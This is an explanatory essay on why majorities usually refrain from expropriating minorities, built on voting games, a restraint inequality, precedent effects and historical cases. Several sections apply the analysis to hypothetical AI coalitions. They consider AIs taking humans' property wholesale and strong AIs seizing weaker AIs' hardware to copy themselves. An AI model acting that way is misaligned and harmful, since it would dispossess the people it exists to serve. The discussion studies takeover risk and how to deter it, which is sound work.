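# Why majorities usually refrain from expropriating minorities, and whether AI coalitions would

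## Why it needs explaining that majorities leave minorities' property alone

Expropriation means taking a group's property without its consent or adequate compensation, by force or by law. Governments, armies and revolutionary movements have all done it, and since antiquity critics of democracy have expected elected majorities to do it too, because voting gives the larger group power over the smaller. Yet majorities that could strip a minority of everything usually don't. Some of the reasons economists and political theorists give depend on human sympathy, and others only on self-interest. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken up the self-interested reasons. If AI systems one day hold most of the power and have no particular sympathy for people, whether people keep what they own may depend on the AIs' self-interest.

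### Taking and taxing

Lawyers use the word "expropriation" more widely. An OECD paper says that, in international investment law, a state expropriates directly when it transfers title to itself or physically seizes an investment. It may do so lawfully if it acts for a public purpose, follows its own law, does not discriminate, and pays compensation. *Assisting States in drafting better investment agreements* (2012), from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, describes the treaty rules as a protection against "arbitrary or uncompensated dispossession". This report needs to explain why majorities refrain from the uncompensated kind. A state that pays full price for a field it wants for a railway leaves the farmer about as rich as before and gives the neighbours little to worry about.

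Taxation is harder to distinguish from expropriation, since a tax also takes property from people who may have voted against it. In *Bargaining and Voting*, Dan Usher (2010) separates the two by what people vote on. In ordinary redistribution, they vote only on how steep the tax should be, and the result applies to everyone. In what Usher calls the political allocation of income, the government sets each person's income, so a majority can choose which people to impoverish.

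Redistribution also has a stopping point that expropriation lacks. A steeper tax moves money towards the poor, but it also shrinks total income, because people shift their effort into things that the state taxes less. At some rate the median voter (the one with as many people wanting more redistribution as wanting less) would lose as much from further shrinkage as they would gain from the transfer, and the majority stops there, with the rich still richer than the poor. Nothing comparable stops a majority that singles out people by name. Usher grants that the border between redistribution and expropriation is unclear. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a strict enough reading of it would rule out all redistribution from rich to poor. On the other hand, a 100 percent tax on the residents of one province would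 be a tax in name only.

### Three people and a sum of money

A winning coalition is a set of agents with enough votes or force to impose its decision on everyone else. Under majority rule, any group of more than half the voters is a winning coalition. An army that nobody can resist is also one, even if it has few soldiers.

The smallest example has three people dividing a sum by majority vote. It appears in *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of the 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent* by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of politics. In their version, the sum is an outside grant for mending three roads. Any two people can outvote the other one, so the expected outcomes are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). One person gets nothing, but nobody is poorer than before the grant. If the three instead vote on what they already own,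 a third each, any two can award themselves half each. They each gain a sixth, and the other person loses everything.

The majority can gain from expropriating the minority even when the process wastes wealth. Suppose that the two cannot hand themselves the money directly, but have to tax everybody and spend the proceeds on their own roads, and that each dollar spent on road-mending brings only five sixths of a dollar in benefits. The result is (5/12, 5/12, 0). The group has lost a sixth of its wealth, but each member of the majority has gained a twelfth of the group's original wealth. According to Buchanan and Tullock, the majority gains from any project that returns to it more than the two thirds its members owned to begin with, so up to a third of the total can be lost.

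Usher illustrates what he calls the exploitation problem with five people who share 150 units of income. Three of them can replace an even split of 30 each with (50, 50, 50, 0, 0). The two losers can then tempt one of the winners away with (60, 0, 0, 45, 45), another majority can overturn that, and so on without end. The original three may still hold together if each fears being left out of the next deal. The instability is little comfort to minorities, because it leaves open who will be expropriated but gives little reason to think that nobody will be.

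At the Putney debates of 1647, where the victors of the English Civil War argued over who should vote, Henry Ireton objected to basing the vote on natural right. If everyone had an equal right to choose their governors, he asked, "why I may not by the same right take your property". Usher thinks Ireton was right for his time, because there was no income tax and poor voters who started taking land and goods would have had no obvious place to stop. The vote did spread to the poor over the following centuries, but the rich mostly kept their property.

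### Why the other states don't take Alaska

Guive Assadi gives a modern version in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, puts Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The puzzle is why the other 49 states don't take it and share it out.

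The legal ban on such a taking doesn't fully explain the restraint, because the 49 states could change the law. A constitutional amendment needs the agreement of three quarters of the states, so it would pass even if eleven of the 49 refused. Law does make the taking harder. Usher treats second chambers, independent courts and the division between state and federal government as deliberate obstacles, meant to make a predatory majority so hard to assemble that the attempt is no longer worthwhile. These obstacles can work even if the majority has no affection for the victims, but only if people keep obeying rules that they have the power to rewrite, and that obedience is part of what needs explaining.

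Affection surely explains part of this restraint, as Assadi accepts. Other Americans have relatives in Alaska or think of Alaskans as their own people. This is the only explanation that consists entirely of human feeling, so it can't be relied on where the feeling is missing. A general respect for ownership would be a similar feeling, but Assadi doubts that it is innate. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, whose groups mocked, shunned and sometimes killed skilled hunters who wouldn't share their meat. That is decent evidence against an instinct for private property, though not against sympathy for particular people.

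The 49 states could also suffer heavy losses in a fight with Alaska, even though they would win. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Daniel Filan points out that Alaskans own a lot of guns, and Assadi adds that insurgents often do serious damage to much stronger opponents. These losses are material, but emotion plays an indirect part, because people who fight on in a lost war often do it out of anger or loyalty.

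Lost output is a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on feeling. Owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, and the takers find less to buy with what they took. Assadi's example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In the interview he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so these losses can't all be attributed to the policy. The example is also hard to apply to Alaska, because the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas Alaskans are about 0.2 percent of Americans. War Communism is evidence of the harm general insecurity does, but much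 weaker evidence that one limited taking would produce general insecurity.

Assadi gives the most weight to the remaining explanation, the fear of being next, and to the economic collapse that fear would cause. If 49 states can take Alaska's property, 48 of them can then take Wyoming's. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. He argues that it can survive without affection, shared values or a balance of force, as long as owners have something to lose and some expectation of what other people will do.

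### How much fear is enough

A simple inequality, the restraint condition, puts these reasons on one scale. A member of the majority does better by leaving the minority's property alone if

$$\frac{W}{m} < c + \delta p L$$

The left side is the minority's wealth $W$ divided equally among $m$ takers. On the right, $c$ is each taker's share of the costs of the taking, which include the fight, legal friction and lost output. $L$ is what the taker already owns, and $p$ is how much a successful taking raises the chance that the taker will lose $L$ to a later one. The factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, discounts that loss because it lies in the future. There is no term for affection, but one could be added on the right.

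For Alaska, $W$ is $1 trillion and $m$ is the 341 million other Americans, so the prize is about $2,900 each. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) puts the net worth of American households and nonprofit organisations at $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026, which makes $L$ about $573,000 per person. If we favour the takers by assuming no fight and no lost output ($c = 0$), and count future losses in full ($\delta = 1$), the condition holds if $p$ is greater than 2,900/573,000, or about half of one percent. An American of average wealth should therefore leave Alaska alone if taking it would add more than about one chance in 195 of losing everything later.

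Lost output alone could erase the average taker's gain. It would be enough for the seizure to lower the value of everything Americans own by half a percent. For comparison, American household wealth grew by $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly thirteen times the total amount that would be seized.

The $1 trillion figure probably overstates what the takers would gain, too. It is about $1.36 million per Alaskan, more than twice the national average for household wealth per person, because it covers all non-federal property, not just residents' private wealth. If Alaskans were as rich as other Americans, taking their private wealth would bring each taker about $1,200, and the necessary $p$ would drop to about 0.2 percent.

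However, these figures are averages, and richer households own a disproportionate share of American wealth. The calculation gives a very different result for someone with little to lose.

| What the taker owns | Smallest $p$ that deters, future losses counted in full | Smallest $p$ that deters, future losses counted at half |
|---|---|---|
| $573,000 (the average) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| $100,000 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
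| $10,000 | 29% | 59% |

Discounting at 3.5 percent a year roughly halves the weight of a loss twenty years away. Anyone who owns less than $2,900 has no such reason to hold back, even if they are certain they will be next. Fear for their own property therefore doesn't restrain people who have little or none, which was Ireton's worry.

The size of the minority also matters. When everyone owns the same amount and $c$ is zero, the smallest $p$ that deters, before any discounting, is the number of victims divided by the number of takers. In the three-person division that is one half, so each of the two takers would need to expect at least an even chance of being the next to lose everything. Robbing a small minority gains each taker so little that a small perceived risk of being next is enough to deter them. But if the minority is also unusual, robbing it may not make anyone else worry about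 being next.

The arithmetic gives only the minimum $p$ required, and someone who thought Alaska a special case might put the actual $p$ close to zero. The condition also ignores the chance that today's taker will be a taker again tomorrow. Buchanan and Tullock note that a person who enters the three-way division not knowing which side they will be on has two chances in three of ending with a half, so their average share is the third they started with. If takings waste nothing and people care only about averages, a future full of takings is therefore no worse than one without them. Waste gives people a reason to fear such a future, since the wasteful roads lower the average from a third to 5/18. So does the fact that losing everything hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

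### The same question about AI

Assadi uses Alaska as an analogy for AI, and he ends his essay by referring readers to *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 piece by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had asked a class of students what robots they wanted in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop were happy to have powerful robots as long as the robots had the right values. Hanson thought the experts also missed the main point, and compared the choice to picking a country to retire to. Retirees have little labour to sell, and they want cheap goods, agreeable company and safety from thieves. The locals' answers to a survey about values hardly matter to them. People living among far more capable robots would be in a similar position. Hanson therefore advised preferring law-abiding robots and, above all, sharing one law with them. If robots kept the peace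 with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on what they owned.

In the restraint condition, a shared law keeps $p$ above zero, because an AI that helps break the law at humans' expense weakens its own protection. Assadi adds that an AI that is not allowed to own anything has nothing to lose, so $L$ is zero and no value of $p$ will deter it. This is one of his reasons for proposing that AIs should earn wages and hold property.

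Writers disagree about whether any of this would protect people. Simon Lermen, in *on owning galaxies*, a post from January 2026, derides the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy their holders moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument from precedent in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs could scrupulously respect one another's property and still take everything from humans without making any AI feel less safe, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. Filan makes a similar objection in the interview, saying that he could easily find himself in an Alaskan's position, whereas a highly productive AI is not in the position of a human who produces nothing.

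If they are right, $p$ is near zero for an AI and the condition reduces to $W/m < c$. Humans who do no useful work take no output with them, and if they can't resist much either, $c$ is also close to zero. Even a small prize would then be worth taking. Assadi replies that $p$ would not be zero, because an AI that is capable today will later be obsolete while still holding the property it built up when it was useful, and a rule that lets the strong strip the useless would then apply to it. Whether $p$ is zero matters more than the exact amounts at stake. If an AI owned two hundred times its share of the loot, an extra risk of about half a percent would be enough to make it hold back, as with the average American in the case of Alaska. If it saw no extra risk, its own property would give it no reason to hold back, however much it owned.

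## Fear of setting a precedent, and whether past takings spread

$p$ depends on what people conclude when they see a taking succeed. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about risks from AI, considered this in response to Hanson's advice to rely on law. She had thought that law would protect people only while AI was about as intellectually weak as they were, but thinking about how majorities form partly changed her mind.

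### From one taking to the next

Grace doubts that reasoning about one strong agent and one weak one carries over to a world with many of each. With only two agents, the strong one seems to gain from taking the weak one's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. By that comparison, AI could gain from taking humans' property soon after overtaking them.

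Without law, if nobody is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Grace describes law as a way to prevent this. The members of a very large group commit in advance to help whoever is losing a smaller fight, so a gang that could easily rob its victim has to face the whole group. This protects even people with no power, as long as the members who hold most of the group's power keep their commitment.

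The powerful could change their minds, however. Suppose a majority could take everything from a weak minority at no risk. Its members would gain at first, but they would then belong to a smaller group that had just seen a majority form and succeed. Anyone organising another taking would find recruits more easily, because joining is worthwhile only if enough others join, and people would now have more reason to expect that others will. Many of those who could join the first majority therefore face a significant chance of being in the next minority, which makes the first taking worth less to them.

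The restraint condition only has to hold for enough of the majority to leave the rest short of a winning coalition, and it doesn't matter how frightened those agents are as long as they refuse to take part. Suppose ten of a hundred equally powerful agents own something the others want, and any 51 agents can impose a decision. If 40 of the 90 potential takers refuse because they fear being next, the remaining 50 can't act, however safe they feel. If only 39 refuse, the other 51 can go ahead.

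Grace isn't sure that people reason this out in much detail, but she thinks the common belief that chaos follows when law breaks down amounts to the same idea. She also points out that everyday life is a poor test, because most people wouldn't rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so compassion may protect the elderly more than law does. Better evidence would come from people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, certain foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression, which she hadn't researched extensively, is that such people do suffer losses, but much smaller ones than they would without law.

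### Owners who stop building

A taking can also hurt takers who feel perfectly safe, if it frightens the people they buy from. In the interview with Filan, Assadi says a restaurant owner who sees a real chance of losing the restaurant tomorrow might not clean the floors.

Simple arithmetic shows how sensitive investment can be. Suppose a project costs $100 to build and then earns $8 a year indefinitely. If the interest rate is $r$ and the owner expects a yearly chance $h$ of losing the project, it is worth

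$$V = \frac{8}{r+h}$$

At 5 percent interest and with no risk of loss, the project is worth $160. A risk of 1 percent a year lowers that to $133. At 3 percent a year, the project is worth exactly what it costs, and above that nobody builds it. Less profitable projects stop being worthwhile at lower risks. One that earns $5.50 a year isn't worth building once the risk passes half a percent a year.

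In the restraint condition this loss is part of $c$, so it could restrain even a group with no reason to be afraid. Filan imagines a workforce made up of 60 percent highly capable AIs that will never become obsolete and 40 percent weaker AIs. Assadi replies that if the strong AIs expropriated humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answers that the strong AIs could then seize the weaker ones' hardware and run more copies of themselves on it. The threat of a strike therefore helps humans only if the strikers are hard to replace.

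### What an onlooker learns

Whether a taking frightens other owners depends on what they already believed about the majority. Suppose the majority takes the property of group X, and an onlooker who is weak but doesn't belong to X is watching. Before the taking, the onlooker thought the majority might never expropriate anyone, might expropriate anyone weak, or might expropriate only X.

| | Never takes | Takes from anyone weak | Takes only from X |
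|---|---|---|---|
| Target not clearly marked, before | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Target not clearly marked, after | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Target sharply marked, before | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Target sharply marked, after | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The taking rules out the hypothesis that the majority never takes. The other two both predicted it, so they keep their relative sizes and expand to fill the gap. If $a$ is the initial probability that the majority takes from anyone weak, and $b$ the probability that it takes only from X, the onlooker's fear of being next rises from $a$ to

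$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The onlooker's fear increases tenfold in both cases because the onlooker had put the chance of any taking at 10 percent. A less expected taking would increase it by a larger factor. But how high the fear ends up depends on how the 10 percent was divided between the hypotheses. When everyone can see beforehand that X is a special case, most of the 10 percent goes to the narrow hypothesis, and the onlooker's fear rises to one in ten instead of an even chance. Grace makes the same point, saying that an obvious enough boundary can make a taking look like a special case.

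Fear of setting a precedent can still matter when the mark is sharp. In the Alaska example, an extra risk of only about half a percent was enough to deter an American of average wealth, and the rises here are 45 percentage points without the mark and 9 with it. If the chance of any taking is still 10 percent, the rise would be too small to deter the average American only if they gave the broad hypothesis less than about one chance in 1,800. Someone who owns $10,000 needed an extra risk of 29 percent, so only the unmarked case would deter them.

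Those figures assume that the onlooker is already weak. A strong member of the majority has to multiply them by its chance of becoming weak later. If that chance is one in twenty, the rises shrink to 2.25 and 0.45 percentage points, and the smaller is just under what the average American needs. If, as Assadi argues, every AI will eventually be obsolete, an AI in the majority should put that chance much higher.

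A taking can frighten people without giving them a reason to prevent it. Suppose one member of the majority has the deciding vote and already knows that the others want X's property. If they would take from anyone weak, voting no saves X but leaves her in the same danger as before. The taking in the table only reveals a danger, but it would have to create one to give her a reason to vote no. In Grace's argument it does, because a successful taking shows everyone what everyone else is willing to join. The $p$ in the restraint condition covers only the danger that the taking creates, which may be much smaller than the rise in people's fear.

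A later taking from outside X would be far more alarming than the first, because it would rule out the narrow hypothesis. An onlooker who had put the danger at 10 percent would have to raise it to 100. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for his lines about not speaking out when the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed that X excluded these Christians, but the regime included them.

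### A whole country's property

War Communism, Assadi's main historical evidence, was as destructive as he says. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969) puts the output of Russia's large-scale industry in 1921 at 21 percent of its 1913 level, which fits Assadi's figure. Total industrial output was at 31 percent and agricultural output at 60 percent. Coal production fell from 29 million tons to 9 million. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison reconstructed Russia's national income and found that the economy held up better in the First World War than historians had thought and did correspondingly worse in the civil war, when income per head fell to less than half its 1913 level.

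The civil war accounts for some of this collapse. Fighting cut the factories off from fuel and raw materials, and a blockade stopped most foreign trade. Drought also damaged the 1921 harvest. The best evidence about incentives is the recovery that began after March 1921, when the Bolsheviks replaced grain requisitioning with a tax and let peasants sell what remained. Farm output was back to around its pre-war level by the middle of the decade. The end of the fighting surely helped, but peasants also had a reason to sow more once they could keep part of the extra crop.

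The Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner, so none of this shows how onlookers react to a narrow taking. A peasant in 1919 didn't need to infer his own risk from a factory owner's loss, because the state was requisitioning his grain. In the table's terms, Russians already knew the government would take from anyone.

### Takings aimed at one group

The dissolution of the English monasteries was narrower. In 1536 Parliament gave Henry VIII the property of religious houses with incomes below £200 a year. The act described the larger houses favourably, so their abbots might have thought themselves safe. By 1540 the Crown had taken the larger houses' property too. In 1547 Parliament gave Edward VI the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead.

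Some people expected the taking to spread. The Lincolnshire rising of October 1536 began among rumours that the Crown would seize the silver of parish churches. The Crown didn't do so then, but Edward's government confiscated much of it in 1552 and 1553. The limit of £200 a year lasted less than four years. Over about seventeen years the taking spread a long way within the Church, but it didn't develop into a general attack on lay landowners, many of whom bought monastic land from the Crown. The buyers kept their estates even when Mary I, who thought the original taking was wrong, restored Catholicism in the 1550s.

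*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (2021), by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, compares parishes by how much monastic income each had before the dissolution. Parishes with more monastic income later had more textile mills, a larger share of people working outside agriculture, and more gentry and holders of agricultural patents. This counts against the view that a taking depresses investment wherever it happens. A plausible reason is that the monasteries rarely sold their land, while its new owners could trade and improve it. But the comparison can't detect a nationwide fear of further takings, because that would have lowered investment in every parish alike.

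Takings from foreign companies are much more numerous. In *Foreign Enterprise and Forced Divestment in LDCs* (1980), Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts between 1960 and 1976, in which 76 developing countries forced 1,535 firms to give up property. Some of the firms received compensation, so not all of these acts were expropriations in the strict sense. Most governments singled out particular firms or industries and left other foreign investors alone. A government could evidently take a mine or an oilfield without taking everything else foreigners owned.

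Among oil producers, however, nationalisation came in a wave. Kobrin argued in a 1985 article that it had spread by a domino effect, as each government's success encouraged the next. That is close to Grace's mechanism, except that the imitators were other governments and the victims were the same few companies. A shared cause could produce a similar wave. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011) that oil nationalisations from 1960 to 2006 were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Prices rose steeply in the early 1970s, so every producer had more to gain from nationalising at the same time. Takings of foreign firms had become much rarer by the end of that decade, so the wave didn't keep spreading indefinitely.

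Counts of takings leave out investments, such as new mines, that people never made because they feared expropriation. Share prices come closer to measuring that fear. In 2003 Russian prosecutors began a campaign against the oil company Yukos and its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, which ended with the state taking over most of the company's assets. In *Is Political Risk Company-Specific?* (2005), Alexei Goriaev and Konstantin Sonin examined how share prices moved on days when there was news of the case. Yukos lost value. Other private companies were more sensitive to the news than state-controlled ones, especially oil companies and firms that, like Yukos, had been acquired in the controversial privatisation auctions of the 1990s. Investors' fear seems to have spread mainly to companies that resembled Yukos.

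Zimbabwe is the most worrying of these cases for anyone hoping to confine a taking to one group. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's roughly 4,500 white-owned commercial farms, generally without paying for the land. Race and occupation clearly distinguished the victims, but in 2007 parliament still passed a law requiring black Zimbabweans to hold 51 percent of companies, which threatened foreign-owned mines and banks. The economy shrank by more than a third between 2000 and 2008.

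In *The Loss of Property Rights and the Collapse of Zimbabwe* (2005), Craig Richardson blames the land seizures for much of the country's economic decline. Drought, a war in Congo and reckless money printing also did damage. Farmers had borrowed against their land, so when they lost it, the banks lost their collateral. That would have hurt the rest of the economy even if every other owner had felt secure.

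None of these cases isolates the effect Grace describes, because we can't observe what would have happened without the first taking. But they fit the idea that people judge their own danger by how much they resemble the victim. They also show that the risk can extend beyond the first victims, as it did to the larger monasteries.

### Russia's money in Brussels

A current dispute in the European Union depends on the same inference. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of Russian state assets, which Russia still owns but can't use. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, holds about €185 billion of the total. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using the cash that had built up at Euroclear to fund a "reparations loan" to Ukraine of around €140 billion. The Commission maintained that this was not an unlawful seizure.

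Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, objected to the plan in a letter to the Commission's president that November. According to Brussels Signal's *european commission disregards belgian pms fears over russian assets fund plan* (2025), he argued that governments had historically seized such funds only after a war, for reparations, and that seizing them during a war would set a dangerous precedent. Belga's *Belgium attempts to dissuade EU from loaning frozen Russian assets to Ukraine* reports that he also warned that countries with large reserves in Europe might withdraw them. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, wrote that markets outside the EU could see the plan as "confiscation". Investors might then avoid European government bonds, raising governments' borrowing costs. The governor of Belgium's central bank was also concerned about the risks to Euroclear.

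Firestone (2026), who supports using the money, argues in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* that there is a legal way to take Russia's own money as a transfer towards the reparations it owes Ukraine. He adds that some of the cash is a product of the sanctions and doesn't belong to Russia. On this view, X consists of states that wage aggressive war and owe damages for it, so the central banks of other states have little to fear. De Wever's historical point is meant to show that the boundary is less clear. If Europe can take reserves before a war ends and before any settlement fixes the damages, other governments may wonder what else would qualify.

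EU leaders decided in December 2025 to leave the assets where they were. The European Council (2025) agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 and to borrow the money on the capital markets. Of the 27 national leaders, 25 supported the text. Ukraine must repay the loan only once it receives reparations. Until then the assets stay immobilised, and the EU reserves the right to use them to repay the loan, subject to EU and international law. The leaders also asked for more work on the reparations loan. According to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025), that plan had proved unworkable for the time being, mainly because of Belgium's resistance.

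The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda* (2026) reports that in August 2026 four member states were urging the EU to reopen the argument, and the Commission said that using the assets was still under consideration. In September the Commission was again working on ways to take the money, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). One option was to move about €200 billion into a separate entity.

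Ukraine's president asked EU leaders in October for another €70 billion for 2027, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said on the radio that he wanted to "take that money". De Wever told the Belgian parliament he was certain the Commission wouldn't propose it, but he couldn't rule out another attempt by other member states. *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he had warned his fellow leaders that even talking that way could have legal consequences. The EU was still divided at the start of December, and the Dutch foreign ministry acknowledged a lack of progress, according to *Вести счеты* (Фенин, 2026), an article in the pro-government Russian newspaper Izvestia.

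It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from fear of the precedent. Even a slight loss of confidence could be expensive. Borrowing €90 billion at 3 percent interest costs €2.7 billion a year. EU governments together owe roughly €15 trillion, so if taking the assets raised their average borrowing cost by 0.02 percentage points, they would eventually pay about €3 billion more a year. But EU taxpayers may also have to repay the €90 billion itself if Russia never pays reparations and the EU never uses the assets.

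Nobody has measured how a seizure would affect borrowing costs. Urbain said in November 2026 that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). But her company, Euroclear, would be in the most trouble if the Russian assets were seized, since by her account they make up more than 80 percent of its balance sheet. The euro's share of the world's foreign-exchange reserves stayed near a fifth from 2021 to 2025, so immobilising the assets caused no obvious flight from the currency. However, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average over the previous decade. Foreign governments can't freeze or seize gold that a central bank stores in its own country, though central banks had other reasons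 to want gold, including inflation. Reserve managers may also regard freezing assets as much less serious than taking them.

Belgium also had more immediate reasons to refuse. Euroclear is based there, so Belgium would face the main liability if Russia won in court, and it feared retaliation. Russia's central bank is already in litigation with Euroclear in Brussels. It has asked a court to send a bailiff for documents that might show coordination between Euroclear and EU institutions, and the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). In the restraint condition, these are direct costs of the taking, which would count even if no other country ever lost its reserves.

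De Wever's conditions suggest that the direct costs mattered a lot to him. According to Euronews (2025), his letter did not rule out the loan, provided that other member states gave "legally binding, unconditional, irrevocable, on-demand, joint and several guarantees" covering the €185 billion and the potential fallout, including arbitration costs and lost interest. Such guarantees would have protected Belgium from most of the bill, but they wouldn't have reassured a foreign central bank that its own reserves were safe. If the other governments had accepted his terms, Belgium could have agreed to the loan, and the EU would have set the precedent anyway.

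## Why members of a winning coalition hesitate to eliminate one another

Grace's argument depends on uncertainty, because people fear the precedent when they can't be sure which expropriations others would join. But even agents who predict one another perfectly can have reason to be afraid. If the victim was holding somebody stronger in check, removing the victim exposes the takers to that stronger party, even if nobody learns anything from the removal. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this danger.

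The model is meant for juntas and politburos, where no court or constitution limits what the strongest group can do. The losing side is stripped of its power as well as its share of the spoils, so the model is a better guide to purges than to ordinary confiscation. A majority that took only a minority's money, and not its votes or weapons, wouldn't change who could overpower whom.

### The rules of elimination

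Each agent $i$ has a fixed amount of power $\gamma_i$, which might stand for votes, money or soldiers, and a coalition's power $\gamma(X)$ is the sum of its members' powers. Inside a coalition $X$, a smaller group $Y$ wins if

$$\gamma(Y) > \alpha\,\gamma(X)$$

where the threshold $\alpha$ is at least one half and less than one. The winners can eliminate everyone else in $X$. After that only $Y$ remains, and any group that wins inside $Y$ can do the same again. When the eliminations stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

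Each agent knows how powerful the others are and thinks through all the later rounds. But agents can't commit, meaning they can't bind their future selves to a promise so that others can rely on it. An agent can say that it won't turn on its partners afterwards, but they have no reason to believe it.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it could eliminate the rest and then be self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, so we avoid circularity by starting with the smallest coalitions. A single agent is self-enforcing because nobody is left to eliminate it. From that we can work out which pairs are self-enforcing, then from the single agents and pairs which trios are, and so on.

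The ultimate ruling coalition is the one that remains when no further elimination is worthwhile for those able to carry it out. To find it for any starting group:

1. List the smaller groups that would win inside it.
2. Cross out those that aren't self-enforcing.
3. If nothing is left on the list, the whole group survives. Otherwise the survivors are the remaining group with the least total power.

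Each surviving agent's share of the prize is its own power divided by its coalition's total power, so it does best with the weakest partners that still let the coalition win. Any two winning coalitions have a member in common, because each holds more than half the power, and that member prefers the coalition with less total power. The agents reach the final coalition in one step, because anyone who expects to be eliminated in a second round refuses to help in the first.

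### Who survives under a simple majority

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one half and that each agent is named after its power, so Agent 5 has a power of 5. A coalition of two agents with unequal power is never stable, because the stronger has more than half the power and eliminates the weaker.

Three agents are stable if none is stronger than the other two combined. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could eliminate the third. But if Agent 3 helped Agent 4 eliminate Agent 5, Agent 4 would then be strong enough to eliminate Agent 3. The weaker member of any pair faces the same danger, so it refuses to join. This is slippery-slope deterrence, where an agent refuses a profitable taking because it would lead to a later one in which that agent loses. In the restraint condition, $p$ is 1 for the weaker partner, and the taking itself creates the danger.

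The deterrence depends on patience. In the model, agents receive their shares only after the last elimination, so nobody gains from belonging to a coalition that soon breaks up. If agents instead collected their shares every period, Agent 3 would get 3/7 of the prize for one period and then nothing by joining Agent 4, compared with a quarter in every period by refusing. It would gain by joining if it gave each period less than 5/12 of the weight of the one before. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, find the same dependence on patience in a ruler who would gain from sharing some power with the middle class. A patient ruler refuses to share, because the middle class would then take the rest.

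With four agents, the outcome is harder to guess. If the powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, Agents 3, 4 and 5 hold 12 of the 22 units and can eliminate Agent 10. They can do so safely because the remaining trio is stable. Agent 10 can't save itself by recruiting some of them, since they all know it would outweigh any two of them and could eliminate them next.

If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker agents could again eliminate the strongest, but Agents 2 and 4 refuse because Agent 7 would then outweigh them combined. Agents 4, 7 and 10 would be stable as a trio, because Agent 10 has less power than the other two combined (11), so they eliminate Agent 2.

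A weak agent can be perfectly safe if stronger agents need it. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of four agents with powers 3, 7, 11 and 20. Agents 3, 7 and 11 together just outweigh Agent 20. Without Agent 3, the other two wouldn't, and Agent 20 would eliminate them both. Agent 3 is therefore pivotal, meaning that its removal would change which coalitions can win. Agent 20 is safe too, because Agents 3 and 7 need it to hold Agent 11 in check. A group with almost no power is much less likely to be needed in this way.

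Being strong can therefore be a disadvantage. *Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper on coalitions whose members can renegotiate how to divide the prize after winning, predicts a similar disadvantage for strong players and reports that laboratory experiments confirmed it.

### Nearly equal agents

When all the agents have almost the same power, the number who survive depends only on how many there were at the start. A single agent is stable, but a pair is not. Three agents are stable because only a pair could win within the trio, and that pair would be unstable. Four, five or six agents are unstable because some trio has more than half the power and would be stable after eliminating the rest. Seven are stable because winning takes at least four, and no group of four, five or six is stable. Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

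| Agents at the start | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 126 | 63 |
| 127 | 127 |

Adding one agent can determine whether half the group loses everything or nobody loses anything. Among 100 nearly equal agents, the 37 strongest lose, because the others do best with weak partners.

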